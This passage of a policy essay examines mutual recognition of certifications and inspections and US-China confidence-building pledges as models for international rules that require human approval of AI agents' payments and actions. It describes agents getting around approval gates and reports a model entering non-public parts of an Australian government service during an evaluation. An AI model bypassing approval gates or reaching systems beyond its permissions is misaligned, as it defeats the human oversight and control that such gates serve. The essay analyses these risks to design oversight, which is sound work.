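The EU and the United States tried a more ambitious form of recognition in an agreement that took effect in December 1998. It covered telecommunications equipment, electromagnetic compatibility (whether a device disturbs other devices), electrical safety, recreational boats, medical devices and the manufacture of medicines. In most of these sectors, each side kept its own rules but agreed to accept the other's certificates that those rules had been met. A European laboratory could test a telephone against the American rules, and the American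 regulator would accept the result.

This worked for telecommunications and electromagnetic compatibility. The tests mostly produce measurements, and the American telecommunications regulator was already willing to leave much of the testing to private bodies.

The arrangement for electrical safety never came into practical use. OSHA, the American workplace safety agency, insisted on judging European testing bodies under its own procedures. Recognition of medical device checks also made little progress. A large part of the problem was that trade officials had wanted the agreement more than the safety regulators did. If a badly tested machine electrocuted an American worker, people would blame OSHA, not the trade negotiators. An approval treaty could fail in the same way if foreign ministries signed it and left bank supervisors to take the blame if it went wrong.

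The part on medicines is the most relevant to approvals because it covered inspections of how factories operate. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had three years to decide whether European inspectorates were equivalent to its own, but the period ended in 2001 without a result. Work resumed in earnest in 2014, when FDA staff began observing European inspectorates' audits of one another. The FDA recognised the first eight European countries in 2017 and the last in 2019, more than twenty years after the signing. Both sides kept the right to inspect a factory themselves.

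Two close allies with capable regulators took two decades to accept each other's inspections of drug factories. A and B might move faster on payments, because bank records are easier to check than a sterile production line, but a treaty promising full recognition within two years would be hard to believe.

### Security certificates and labels

The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as firewalls, operating systems and smart cards. A licensed laboratory checks the product against a written list of security claims, and a national body issues a certificate. About thirty countries, including the United States, Japan, India and much of Europe, have agreed to accept one another's certificates, but China and Russia are not among them.

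The standard has seven assurance levels, which measure how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product, not how secure it is. Members used to recognise certificates up to level 4. Since 2014 they have generally recognised them only up to level 2, or up to level 4 if members have jointly written detailed requirements for that type of product. Deeper evaluations depend more on each laboratory's judgement, so results from different countries are harder to compare. Experts from other members periodically review each national certification body. The arrangement is not legally binding, and a government can refuse a certificate on national security grounds.

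Even a thorough evaluation can miss a serious fault. In 2017, researchers found that chips from the German company Infineon generated weak cryptographic keys, although the chips had certificates well above the level that the worldwide arrangement recognises. Estonia had to suspend the digital certificates on about 760,000 identity cards. A similar fault could undermine approval records, because anyone who worked out a manager's private key could forge her signature.

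Cybersecurity labels are a simpler form of certificate. In 2020, Singapore introduced a voluntary scheme with four levels for devices such as routers and cameras. Level 1 covers basics such as not using the same default password on every device, and relies largely on the maker's own declaration. At Level 4, a laboratory also tries to break into the device.

Japan became Singapore's fifth partner in mutual recognition of Internet-of-Things security schemes on 1 June 2026, after Finland, Germany, South Korea and Britain, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Singapore Signs Memorandum of Cooperation with Japan* (2026). METI's *Memorandum of Cooperation on Mutual Recognition of Internet-of-Things Security Schemes* (2026), the agreement with Japan's economy ministry, covers only the lowest level of each country's scheme. Singapore's arrangement with Finland reaches level 3. A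 wider group that includes Australia, Canada and the United Arab Emirates has so far agreed only to consider common requirements, according to the agency's *Joint Statement on the Global Cybersecurity Labelling Initiative*.

The labels show that countries can recognise each other's basic checks without first agreeing on the difficult ones. They don't show much about how governments would behave with more at stake, because the scheme has received applications for only just over 1,000 products and governments have little to gain by cheating on labels for products such as light bulbs.

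### How American inspectors got into China

In 2002 the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation, to inspect the firms that audit companies listed on American exchanges. PCAOB inspectors choose some of a firm's past audits and examine the audit papers, which show what the auditors checked and how, instead of redoing the audits. An inspector of approval gates could similarly check A's auditors instead of every factory.

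About 200 Chinese companies, worth about $1.3 trillion, traded in the United States in 2022, but the PCAOB could not properly inspect their auditors. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress* (2022), China's securities regulator limited foreign access to audit papers in 2009 on national security grounds. The two sides signed a memorandum in 2013 and began a pilot inspection in 2016, but the PCAOB soon decided it wasn't getting enough access. *PCAOB Issues Report on China, Hong Kong Determinations* (Flook, 2021) reports that China insisted on reviewing the papers before the inspectors saw them. Other countries had similar secrecy laws, yet the PCAOB had reached workable agreements with more than 20 foreign authorities.

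Congress responded with the *Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act* in 2020, the year that Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed in New York, admitted that employees had invented much of its sales. The law required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock market regulator, to ban trading in a company's shares if a foreign government prevented the PCAOB from inspecting the company's auditor for three consecutive years. A company could return by hiring an auditor that the PCAOB had inspected, but one more year without inspection would then exclude it for at least five years.

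In December 2021 the PCAOB determined that it could not inspect firms in mainland China or Hong Kong, so the first bans were due in 2024. On 26 August 2022 it signed a protocol with China's securities regulator and finance ministry. The law very likely caused the change, since China had refused for well over a decade and gave way as the deadline approached. Two weeks before the signing, however, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, had announced they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. Companies with sensitive records could avoid future inspections by giving up their American listings.

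The two governments never published the protocol, reportedly at China's request. The Congressional Research Service noted that their public descriptions of it appeared to differ in ways that could affect how it worked in practice.

| Question | American description | Chinese description |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the audits? | The PCAOB alone | Both sides communicate thoroughly when planning |
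| Who questions the auditors? | The PCAOB, with direct access | Chinese officials take part in interviews |
| What can inspectors read? | Complete papers without redactions, some of them "view only" | Both regulators must agree on how to treat sensitive data |
| What can they take away? | Whatever they need | Chinese data and secrecy laws apply |

Some of these differences reflect a compromise. The law firm Davis Polk's *U.S. and Chinese regulators made progress on PCAOB oversight* (2022) explains that inspectors would have view-only access to restricted data, such as personal details, and would receive documents through the Chinese regulator. This let China say that its officials had handed over the papers and let the PCAOB say that it had seen everything. The firm also noted that China had dropped a requirement from its draft rules that Chinese authorities do most on-site inspections and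 that foreign regulators rely on the results. In doing so, China gave up its demand for recognition and the United States got its own access.

### The first inspections and what they found

The PCAOB tested its access in practice rather than relying on the signature. It had set three conditions beforehand: it alone would choose what to inspect, its staff would see complete audit papers and keep what they needed, and they could question anyone involved in the audits. According to PCAOB (2022), it then sent more than 30 staff to Hong Kong for nine weeks to test whether these conditions were met.

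The inspectors chose to include the kinds of audit that China had previously kept from them, such as those of large state-owned companies. They started with five audits at two firms, KPMG Huazhen and PwC Hong Kong, and added three more during the inspection, one because of something a firm disclosed on the first day of fieldwork. Late additions are a useful test because the host has little time to clean up files it didn't expect to hand over. The PCAOB also set two deadlines for handing over documents, and the Chinese authorities met both. On 15 December, the PCAOB withdrew its finding that China was blocking inspections.

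In May 2023 the PCAOB reported serious deficiencies in all four audits it examined at KPMG Huazhen and in three of the four it examined at PwC Hong Kong (PCAOB, 2023). The auditors hadn't gathered enough evidence to support their work, but this doesn't mean that the companies' accounts were false. The PCAOB said that first inspections in other countries had produced similar results, and the parties to an approval agreement should expect them too. If the first visit to A finds faulty records at seven out of eight companies, B should ask for the problems to be fixed before it accuses A of bad faith.

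The inspections also led to penalties. In November 2023 the PCAOB fined three firms based in China and four individuals a total of $7.9 million, according to its *All International Updates*. In July 2025 it revoked the registration of Centurion ZD, a Hong Kong firm, over audits of Luckin Coffee and two other companies, as Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Board Chair Presses China Inspection Access on Last Day* (2025) reports. These cases are better evidence of access than the PCAOB's own statements, because they would be hard to build without seeing the firms' files.

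They don't prove that the access was complete. The PCAOB had a strong interest in announcing success, and an inspector may not notice if a Chinese official removed a document beforehand. Republican Senator Rick Scott of Florida and others objected that the agreement let the Chinese government control access to auditors and withhold certain categories of information.

The work also took a lot of staff. If 30 people had worked full time for all nine weeks, they would have spent about 34 person-weeks on each of the eight audits. The real figure is probably lower, because part of the visit went to separate investigations. Even so, B could do this much work for a few of A's large audit firms but not for every company with a purchasing agent.

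### How easily the access could end

By autumn 2026 the arrangement had lasted four years, but it depended on continued support from both governments. In February, SEC chairman Paul Atkins told senators that new PCAOB members would look into suspicions that China was gaming the agreement (Roland, *US SEC's Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*, 2026). In October the PCAOB's new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in mainland China, the first such visit by a head of the board. He watched an inspection in Shanghai and met senior officials in Beijing (China Economic Review, *US top auditor visits China for inspections*, 2026). Inspectors had worked only in Hong Kong in 2022, so the Shanghai inspection suggests that access had widened. The American side said it would not lower its standards and that continued full access remained the key to cooperation (Caixin, *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查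 主席现场观摩*, 2026).

China could end the access in a day by refusing to pass on documents. PCAOB's *Board Determinations Under the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act* explains that the board can respond with a new determination at any time and must consider whether to issue one at least once a year. Since December 2022, the trading ban has applied after two years without inspection instead of three. But the threat of a ban depends on how much China wants to keep its companies listed in New York. If most of them moved their listings to Hong Kong or Shanghai, China would lose little by refusing.

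The American side nearly ended the arrangement. In 2025, Republicans in Congress proposed abolishing the PCAOB and giving its work to the SEC. Erica Williams, then the PCAOB's chair, warned that none of its foreign agreements could pass to the SEC and that renegotiating them could take years, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB chair fights proposal to shut down audit regulator*. ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, argued that China had accepted PCAOB inspectors partly because the PCAOB isn't formally a government agency. That is plausible, though nobody has tested whether China would refuse SEC inspectors. The proposal failed because of a Senate procedural rule unrelated to China.

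An approval agreement would need a similar source of pressure. B could refuse large payments from companies in A whose auditors it can't inspect, which would hurt the manufacturer because it needs the valves. The threat would be much weaker against agents that operate only inside A, since B has nothing to withhold from them. This kind of pressure would also favour countries with large markets. CGTN's *Chinese authorities sign agreement with U.S. on audit oversight* (2022) reported that China described the audit protocol as reciprocal. However, hardly any American companies are listed in mainland China, so Chinese inspectors have little to inspect.

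### Products stay the same, but conduct changes

A certificate for a router covers something fixed. If the router has no shared default password when it is tested, an identical router with the same software won't have one next year either, and B can buy a router in a shop to check. Approval is something people have to keep doing. The manufacturer's gate might pass every test in January, and in February a manager under pressure might give the agent a second set of bank credentials. The gate would still pass the same tests, but the agent could make payments without going through it.

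Country B also can't buy past approvals and test them, as it can with products. The evidence stays in country A, apart from payments and messages that cross the border. Drug factories are a partial exception to this contrast between products and conduct, because inspectors judge how staff work from day to day. But the importing country can also test the pills it receives, whereas an agent's unapproved deletion in A leaves B with nothing to test.

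Financial auditing is a closer precedent for approvals than any of the product schemes. An audit covers what a company did over a whole year, and the auditor keeps papers that a second inspector can examine later. A similar annual audit could report whether every large payment by the manufacturer's agents matched a signed approval and a bank record. The report would come too late to stop a bad payment, but it would cover the whole year's payments, whereas a certificate from January covers only the software.

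Software updates cause a further problem. A Common Criteria certificate applies only to a specific version and configuration, and an evaluation can take many months. If the provider updates its gate every few weeks, the certified version will usually be out of date. Recognition would have to include a way to approve small updates quickly, or companies would have to choose between a certified gate and a patched one.

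### What countries could recognise now

The log format is the easiest part. If A and B adopt the same fields and encoding for approval records, each can publish sample records and check that the other's software reads them correctly, without having to trust the other's inspectors. A shared format would let B's inspector read A's logs, but she couldn't tell from the format whether they were true or complete.

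Gate software is also a good candidate because laboratories could certify it without certifying the agent. An agent's behaviour may change whenever its provider replaces the underlying model, but a separate gate that holds the bank credentials can apply the same checks whichever model sends the request. To test the gate, laboratories could change an account number after approval, reuse an old approval, let a request expire, or leave one unanswered. The gate should block the payment every time. B could repeat these tests on its own copy with little effort.

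Governments could follow the Common Criteria by first writing common requirements for approval gates and then recognising certificates only for products that meet them. Singapore's labels suggest starting with a basic level. Each certificate should include the hash of the tested program, so that a company could later use secure hardware to show that it was running that version.

China's Implementation Opinions on agents call for "mutual recognition of certification and testing results", most likely meaning recognition within China. The phrase, in Geopolitechs' translation, is from Clause 12, which encourages independent testing of agents' functionality, performance, quality and compliance. The clause doesn't mention foreign governments or laboratories, it appears among measures to improve services for companies, and its stated purpose is to help users choose agents. Chinese authorities also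 use "mutual recognition" for purely domestic arrangements, such as hospitals accepting each other's blood tests. A different clause, on standards, calls for an active part in writing international standards.

The domestic reading does not rule out an international arrangement later. If Chinese laboratories first have to accept one another's results, they will need common test methods, which foreign governments could compare with their own. But a foreign official who cited clause 12 as a Chinese offer of mutual recognition would be reading too much into it.

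Recognition of auditors would take longest. Accreditation bodies, which check whether laboratories are competent, already recognise one another through an international arrangement with both Chinese and American members. This could help with laboratories that test gates, but it wouldn't oblige China or the United States to accept a foreign auditor's finding that a company had obtained every approval.

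Friendly countries could start with joint inspections, as the FDA and the European inspectorates did. B's staff would watch A's auditors compare approval logs with bank statements, then repeat part of the work themselves on a sample B chose. If the results agreed over several years, B could cut its own checks to occasional visits. Rivals would probably have to copy the audit protocol instead, with inspectors from B choosing the files, reading sensitive ones on a screen in A, and returning each year. That would be expensive, and B would see A's records but would not have to accept any of A's checks.

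## Approval rules as a confidence-building measure between rivals

China let American inspectors see its audit firms' files when Chinese companies were about to lose their New York listings. Few approval rules would come with a threat like that, so for most of what agents do, the fifth premise, that rivals gain by keeping the rule, needs other support. Confidence-building measures might provide it. For more than sixty years, rival states have used them to make promises they could check only partly or not at all, and the United States and China have recently made several such promises about AI.

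### How promises can help without full verification

In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union each promised to maintain its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, and to improve them as it thought necessary. They also promised to tell each other immediately about any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation. Neither could inspect the other's safeguards, but the agreement was still useful because both governments feared a war that neither had chosen. If a Soviet warhead had exploded by accident, Soviet leaders would very much have wanted the United States to know it was not an attack.

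A pledge on AI agents could have the same two parts. Country A would promise to keep approval gates on certain agents and to warn country B quickly if a gate failed.

Other measures make normal behaviour predictable, so that unusual behaviour stands out. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, 35 states agreed to announce military exercises of more than 25,000 troops at least 21 days ahead. Until then, a large exercise near a border could have been training or the start of an invasion, but under the new rule an unannounced one was itself a warning. A government planning a surprise attack had to either announce its troop movements or attract attention by not announcing them. States agreed to inspections that the host couldn't refuse only in 1986, after eleven years of practice with announcements.

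These measures can fail simply because a warning doesn't reach the people who need it. In January 1995 Norway launched a scientific rocket after notifying Russia in advance, but the message never reached the Russian radar crews. They reported a possible missile, and officers brought President Yeltsin the briefcase used to authorise a nuclear launch. Similarly, a warning about an AI agent could reach B's foreign ministry but not the bank supervisors deciding how to respond.

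A rival may also refuse to talk. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing dialogue on AI incidents that draws on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers have discussed safety at sea since 1998. They conclude from past cases that such dialogues last if meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in them. The maritime agreement has a mixed record. It did little to help in April 2001, when a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane and American diplomats spent hours trying to reach someone in Beijing. China suspended the meetings in 2022 because the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in 2024. The talks have therefore been least available when relations were worst, which is also when a malfunctioning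 agent would be most dangerous.

### From Lima to Shenzhen

The United States and China made their first promise about human control of AI on 16 November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments included the statement in their published summaries. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the latest round of talks, calls it the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached.

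This promise is closer to an approval requirement than anything the two sides have agreed since, because it names one action and reserves the decision to humans. But it doesn't define "control". It also covers only the decision, not the information behind it, so a president could keep the promise and still act on a false alarm from an AI warning system. Neither side offered a way to check the promise, and it is credible mainly because hardly any leader would want to hand that decision to a machine.

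The diplomatic arrangements around it didn't last. American and Chinese officials held a first intergovernmental dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but according to Asia Society the dialogue did not continue after the American administration changed. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had let more than two years pass after that meeting. Xiao is deputy director of the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Xinhua (2026) reported in *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to restart the dialogue when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026.

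Xi's state visit to Washington in September produced a dialogue on AI risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which match almost word for word. The main difference is that the White House wrote "super intelligence", or SI, where the Chinese government wrote "AI". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use Trump's preferred term.

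The difference could matter if anyone had to apply the text. If a purchasing agent sent thousands of false orders abroad, that would clearly be an AI incident, but an official who took "super intelligence" literally could decide that it didn't qualify because the agent was an ordinary business program. Berkowitz also noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel. Two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still didn't specify a threshold, staffing or a procedure to follow after an alert.

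*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. However, the two governments agreed to sign a separate memorandum on communication between their militaries in a crisis, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). That memorandum could be more useful than the AI channel in some incidents, since a navy that sees a drone behaving strangely will probably call the other navy first.

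On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the dialogue to include an exchange of best practices for testing models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He was describing a topic for discussion, so neither country had promised anything yet. EconoTimes reported that he had put human authority over consequential decisions on the expected American agenda, but that China's public summary didn't list it. That topic is close to what an approval rule would cover.

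Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC the next day that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions, but AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) contains three versions of what they agreed:

- Humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes".
- AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions".
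- Nobody should launch a major military operation "without a human being involved".

Read literally, the first version covers a drone's choice of which hillside to search. The third covers only the launch, so a general could approve an invasion and leave every later strike to software. All three also leave the human's role unclear. An officer who watches a screen and can press a stop button is "involved", even though nobody has to ask for his approval.

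The Chinese account is different again. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The article doesn't mention military decisions. It presents the statement on AI as Xi's own view, but reports that the two sides "agreed" to draw up an action plan for their relationship.

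China may well have accepted what Bessent described. Governments leave things out of such summaries for many reasons, and Xi's sentence is broad enough to include weapons. But a third country that wanted to hold China to the military promise could cite only what an American finance minister said in a television interview, whereas after Lima it could have quoted Beijing's own text.

| Occasion | American account | Chinese account | Still undefined |
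|---|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same | "Control", and the role of AI in warning systems |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue and an incident channel on "SI" | A dialogue and an incident channel on "AI" | Which incidents count, who answers, what happens next |
| Bessent's remarks, 10 November 2026 | An exchange of practices for keeping human judgement in command | Not listed in the public summary of the dialogue | Which decisions |
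| Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | Human involvement in major military actions | AI should always remain under human control | "Major", "involved", and whether China accepts the military point |

None of the four includes any means of verification. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported on 28 November that neither side had explained how the Shenzhen understanding would work. The two leaders were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

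### Autonomous weapons in Geneva

The day after Bessent's interview, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) that the agreement followed 13 years of discussion and that experts have two years to draft a text. The governments did not decide whether the text will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

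The central dispute throughout has been over human control. Many states and campaign groups want to require "meaningful human control". The United States prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase from its own military policy, which doesn't require a person to approve each attack. In 2022 China proposed banning only "unacceptable" weapons, and the features it listed included having no human control during the whole task and no way to stop the weapon once it had started.

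Warships' defensive guns show how these positions differ. Many warships carry guns that can find and shoot down incoming missiles automatically, because a sailor would have only seconds to respond. The captain gives standing authorisation by switching the gun on in advance. A strict approval requirement would ban this automatic mode, and a ship under missile attack would probably be lost without it. The American wording allows the mode, and the Chinese proposal appears to as well, because the crew can switch the gun off. If "a human being involved" covers the captain's advance authorisation, the Shenzhen understanding changes very little about existing weapons.

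In the same week, the American government advertised a shared principle on human involvement and resisted a quick, binding version of the rule. These positions are compatible, since a government can sincerely support a principle and still not want lawyers to apply it to its weapons. But they suggest that a pledge becomes much harder to get once it would restrict something the governments making it want to do.

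### What a civilian approval rule would add

A civilian rule could be more precise than any of these pledges. "Payments above 100,000 euros" needs much less interpretation than "major military actions", and waiting twenty minutes for a purchasing manager's approval would not create a military risk. The rule would also leave records that a government could show to a rival after something went wrong.

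Analysts in both countries worry about such incidents. The newsletter aisafetychina reports a Chinese expert's warning that other countries could misread a malfunctioning AI system as a deliberate attack, and CISS has warned similarly about cyber incidents that involve AI. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the United States and China have no shared criteria for which incidents call for notice, which leaves room for such misreadings.

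Suppose AI agents at a partly state-owned logistics company in country A send 4,000 strange payment orders to banks in country B one night and jam the banks' systems. B's government has to decide by morning whether A attacked its banks, a criminal took over the agents, or the agents malfunctioned. If A required human approval for such payments, B could ask for the approval records.

| What the records show | Likeliest explanation | What else could produce the same records |
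|---|---|---|
| Valid approvals for these exact orders | Somebody ordered the payments | A stolen key, or a tired approver who clicked on everything |
| Approvals for different orders | Someone or something changed the orders after approval | A faulty gate |
| Several refused requests, then payments by another route | The agents got around the gate | A staged malfunction |
| No requests and no approvals | The agents never reached the gate | An order given by telephone |

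The last row shows a serious weakness in approval records. An official who wants to attack B's banks won't ask for a signed approval first, so an attack could leave the same empty log as a malfunction. The records are therefore better evidence that someone gave an order than that no one did. The record in the third row is much more useful to an innocent government, because it shows a person trying to stop the agents before any harm occurred.

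How far B should change its mind depends on how much easier the records are to produce if A is telling the truth. In terms of odds,

odds of an order after seeing the records = odds before × P(records | order) / P(records | malfunction)

Suppose B initially thinks it equally likely that A ordered the attack and that A's agents malfunctioned. If the agents malfunctioned, A has an 80 percent chance of being able to hand over records of refused requests. If A ordered the attack, it has a 20 percent chance of forging such records convincingly. Once A hands over convincing records, the odds that it ordered the attack are 20 to 80, so B should lower its estimate of that probability from 50 to 20 percent. If A could forge the records as easily as it could produce real ones, B should stay at 50 percent.

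An outside time stamp makes a large difference here. If the company files the hash of its log every hour with a service in a third country, A would have to fake the refusals before the attack. That might cut A's chance of forging them successfully to 5 percent, and the probability of an order would fall to about 6 percent. All these inputs are invented, and no government could measure them exactly, but they show why an agreement should prioritize the time stamp, even though it can't prove that the log is complete.

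A has to send the records quickly, because B's government wants to know by morning and a request for legal assistance can take months. A could use the incident channel if the two countries had already agreed on the format, who sends what, and how much A may black out. Without that agreement, A could send only an assurance that it hadn't meant any harm, and a guilty government would send the same assurance.

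One incident suggests both the use and the limits of this idea. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI said that one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health insurance statistics during an internal training and evaluation exercise in June 2026. The company reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Australia is a close American ally and had little reason to suspect an attack. If the service had belonged to a Chinese ministry, a statement from a leading American AI company would have reassured few people there.

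Records of the task OpenAI's staff set and the permissions they gave the model would have been better evidence. A list of approvals might have added nothing, because a company wouldn't include a break-in among the actions a manager can approve. For this type of incident, a rule would have to require records of what the agent was told to do as well as what people approved.

### Reasons to distrust the records and the pledge

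A may worry even more about genuine approval records than about forged ones. Under the UN International Law Commission's 2001 rules on state responsibility, a state is responsible for private conduct that it instructed, directed or controlled. If an official in A signed the approval for the 4,000 orders, B has almost everything it needs to blame A. But the official may have approved them innocently, thinking they were a test or a routine batch and not understanding what they would do to B's banks.

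Officials who know that foreigners will see the approval records will avoid signing. They could give orders by telephone, or sign only a vague standing authorisation. An approval rule might then make the records less informative than they were before anyone planned to share them.

The international rules for investigating air accidents offer a partial answer. They make preventing further accidents the sole purpose of an investigation and leave assigning blame to others. A and B could likewise agree not to use records from the incident channel in court or as grounds for sanctions. This agreement would probably hold for a jammed payment system. It would not hold if a signed order to attack a hospital were discovered, and A would know that when deciding what to send.

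A will also be tempted to send records only when they clear it. B can't safely treat a refusal as a confession, because A might be protecting trade secrets or be embarrassed by a badly kept log. In the example with even odds, an honest government has a 20 percent chance of having no good records to show. If A shows none, B should put the probability of an order at 80 percent. Exchanging records after every incident above some size, including minor and routine ones, would help. A refusal would then break with normal practice, much as an unannounced military exercise did after Helsinki.

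A pledge can even make an accident look worse. If A has promised B that a person approves every large payment, and B believes it, B will infer that someone in A approved the 4,000 orders. Without the pledge, B might have guessed that badly tested software had failed. A should therefore promise to require approval and to report failures of the approval gate, but it shouldn't promise that no agent will ever act without approval. The 1971 agreement sensibly included a promise to report accidents.

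B may also rely too much on the pledge. In 1998 the American and Chinese presidents announced that their countries would no longer aim their strategic nuclear missiles at each other. Neither country could check this, and crews can retarget a modern missile within minutes. The announcement did little harm because neither military dismantled any defences in response. An approval pledge could do more harm if B's banks saw a certified approval on each payment from A and dropped their own fraud checks, because a thief with one stolen key would then find it easier to rob them. B's banks should therefore keep those checks.

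### When cheating pays

Let *G* be what A gains by breaking the rule quietly, *L* what it loses if B catches it, and *p* the probability that B does. Cheating pays unless

G < p × L, or p > G / L

With a gain of 10 and a loss of 40, the probability of detection must exceed 25 percent. This threshold depends only on the ratio of gain to loss, so the units don't matter.

This assumes that A keeps the gain even when caught, as it would with a stolen secret. If B can take the gain back, for example by reversing the payments, A ends up with 10 only when it isn't caught. The condition becomes p > G / (G + L), and 20 percent is enough.

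B can manage with less than a 25 percent chance of catching each violation if A has to keep cheating to get the benefit. Suppose A must run ungated agents for a year to gain its 10. A 2.4 percent chance of detection each month adds up to about 25 percent over twelve months if the months are independent. But they may not be. If A has found a method that B's inspectors can't see at all, cheating for longer doesn't raise the chance that B catches it.

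False accusations weaken the incentive to comply. If B wrongly punishes an honest A with probability *f*, then A loses *f* × *L* on average even when it keeps the rule, and the condition becomes

p − f > G / L

If the chance of a false accusation is 10 percent, B has to catch real cheating more than 35 percent of the time. An inspector who treats every payment without a matching approval as a breach will catch more cheating, but will also make more false accusations because accountants also make payments by hand.

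The loss is as important as the chance of detection, and governments tend to overestimate the loss. If A would gain 10 by breaking the rule and lose only 5 from an angry statement, no inspection system will deter it, because *p* can't exceed 1. A could lose more if B stopped complying too. If B's compliance is worth 2 a month to A, and B would stop complying for twenty months, A stands to lose 40. But B might decide against this, since it would also lose the benefits of A's compliance and perhaps some trade. The American threat over audits was unusually credible because the trading ban was automatic and didn't depend on a president's willingness to start a dispute.

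The gain from skipping approval varies even more. A purchasing department that skips an approval saves a few minutes of a manager's time, which is worth far less than a fine. When a ministry wants to use agents to steal from foreign banks or map a rival's power grid, the gain may be very large. The threshold could then rise from 25 percent to 80 percent in the cases where B is least likely to detect a violation, so the pledge would probably be weakest against the secret operations it is supposed to restrain.

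### When restraint holds without the threat

A needs no threat to make it keep the rule if keeping it is better for A whatever B does. This is plausibly true of the rule for large payments by companies. A's manufacturers lose money when an agent pays a fraudster, so A has reason to require approval even if B doesn't. The same goes for the decision to use nuclear weapons. In these cases *G* is zero or negative, and a state that pledges to keep the rule is mainly informing its rival that it would keep the rule anyway.

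A second possibility is that A prefers to keep the rule only if B keeps it as well. The payoffs to A might look like this, with B's payoffs the same in reverse:

| | B keeps the rule | B drops it |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the rule | 4 | 0 |
| A drops it | 3 | 2 |

If A thinks B will keep the rule with probability *q*, keeping it is worth 4*q* to A and dropping it is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), so keeping it is better when *q* is above two thirds. Neither side wants to cheat a partner who complies, but either may drop the rule for fear that the other will. A government that raises its estimate of *q* from 50 to 70 percent will switch from dropping the rule to keeping it.

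Confidence-building measures help most here, because regular meetings, shared records and honest incident reports can plausibly raise a government's confidence that the other side complies from 50 to 70 percent, even though they can't prove it. They don't help if the temptation to drop the rule is bigger. If the 3 were a 5, A would do better by dropping the rule whether or not B kept it, and more confidence in B would only make A more certain that it could take advantage of B.

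Speed is the most common reason the 3 becomes a 5. An agent that buys scarce valves in three seconds will beat one that waits twenty minutes for a manager's approval, but a factory can tolerate losing a few orders. An agent defending or attacking a network may lose everything in that time. According to The Straits Times, Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. A government that thinks this way about AI as a whole is unlikely to accept delays in its military agents. It might accept them for cross-border payments, where a delay would do it almost no harm.

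If both sides drop the rule to gain speed, neither stays ahead for long, and both end up with fast agents that act without human approval. Each would get 2 in the table instead of the 4 they could have had by keeping the rule. Both may understand this and still not want to be the slower side when a crisis starts. Pledges about weapons are especially vulnerable because the pressure to act quickly is greatest when a mistaken attack would do the most damage.

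The fifth premise therefore holds where delay does little harm. This includes large payments, many official decisions, the launch of a nuclear weapon by a country that isn't afraid of losing its arsenal in a first strike, and probably the start of a major military operation, which already takes weeks to prepare. So Bessent's narrowest version of the Shenzhen understanding is the easiest to keep, but it also requires the least of either army. The premise fails for missile defence and most secret cyber operations.

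An agreement could still reduce the damage when the incentive to comply changes. It could let either side openly suspend the rule for a named class of agents, with a few days' notice or immediately in an emergency. A government under pressure would then have an alternative to cheating, and its rival would at least know that the agents it faced no longer needed human approval.
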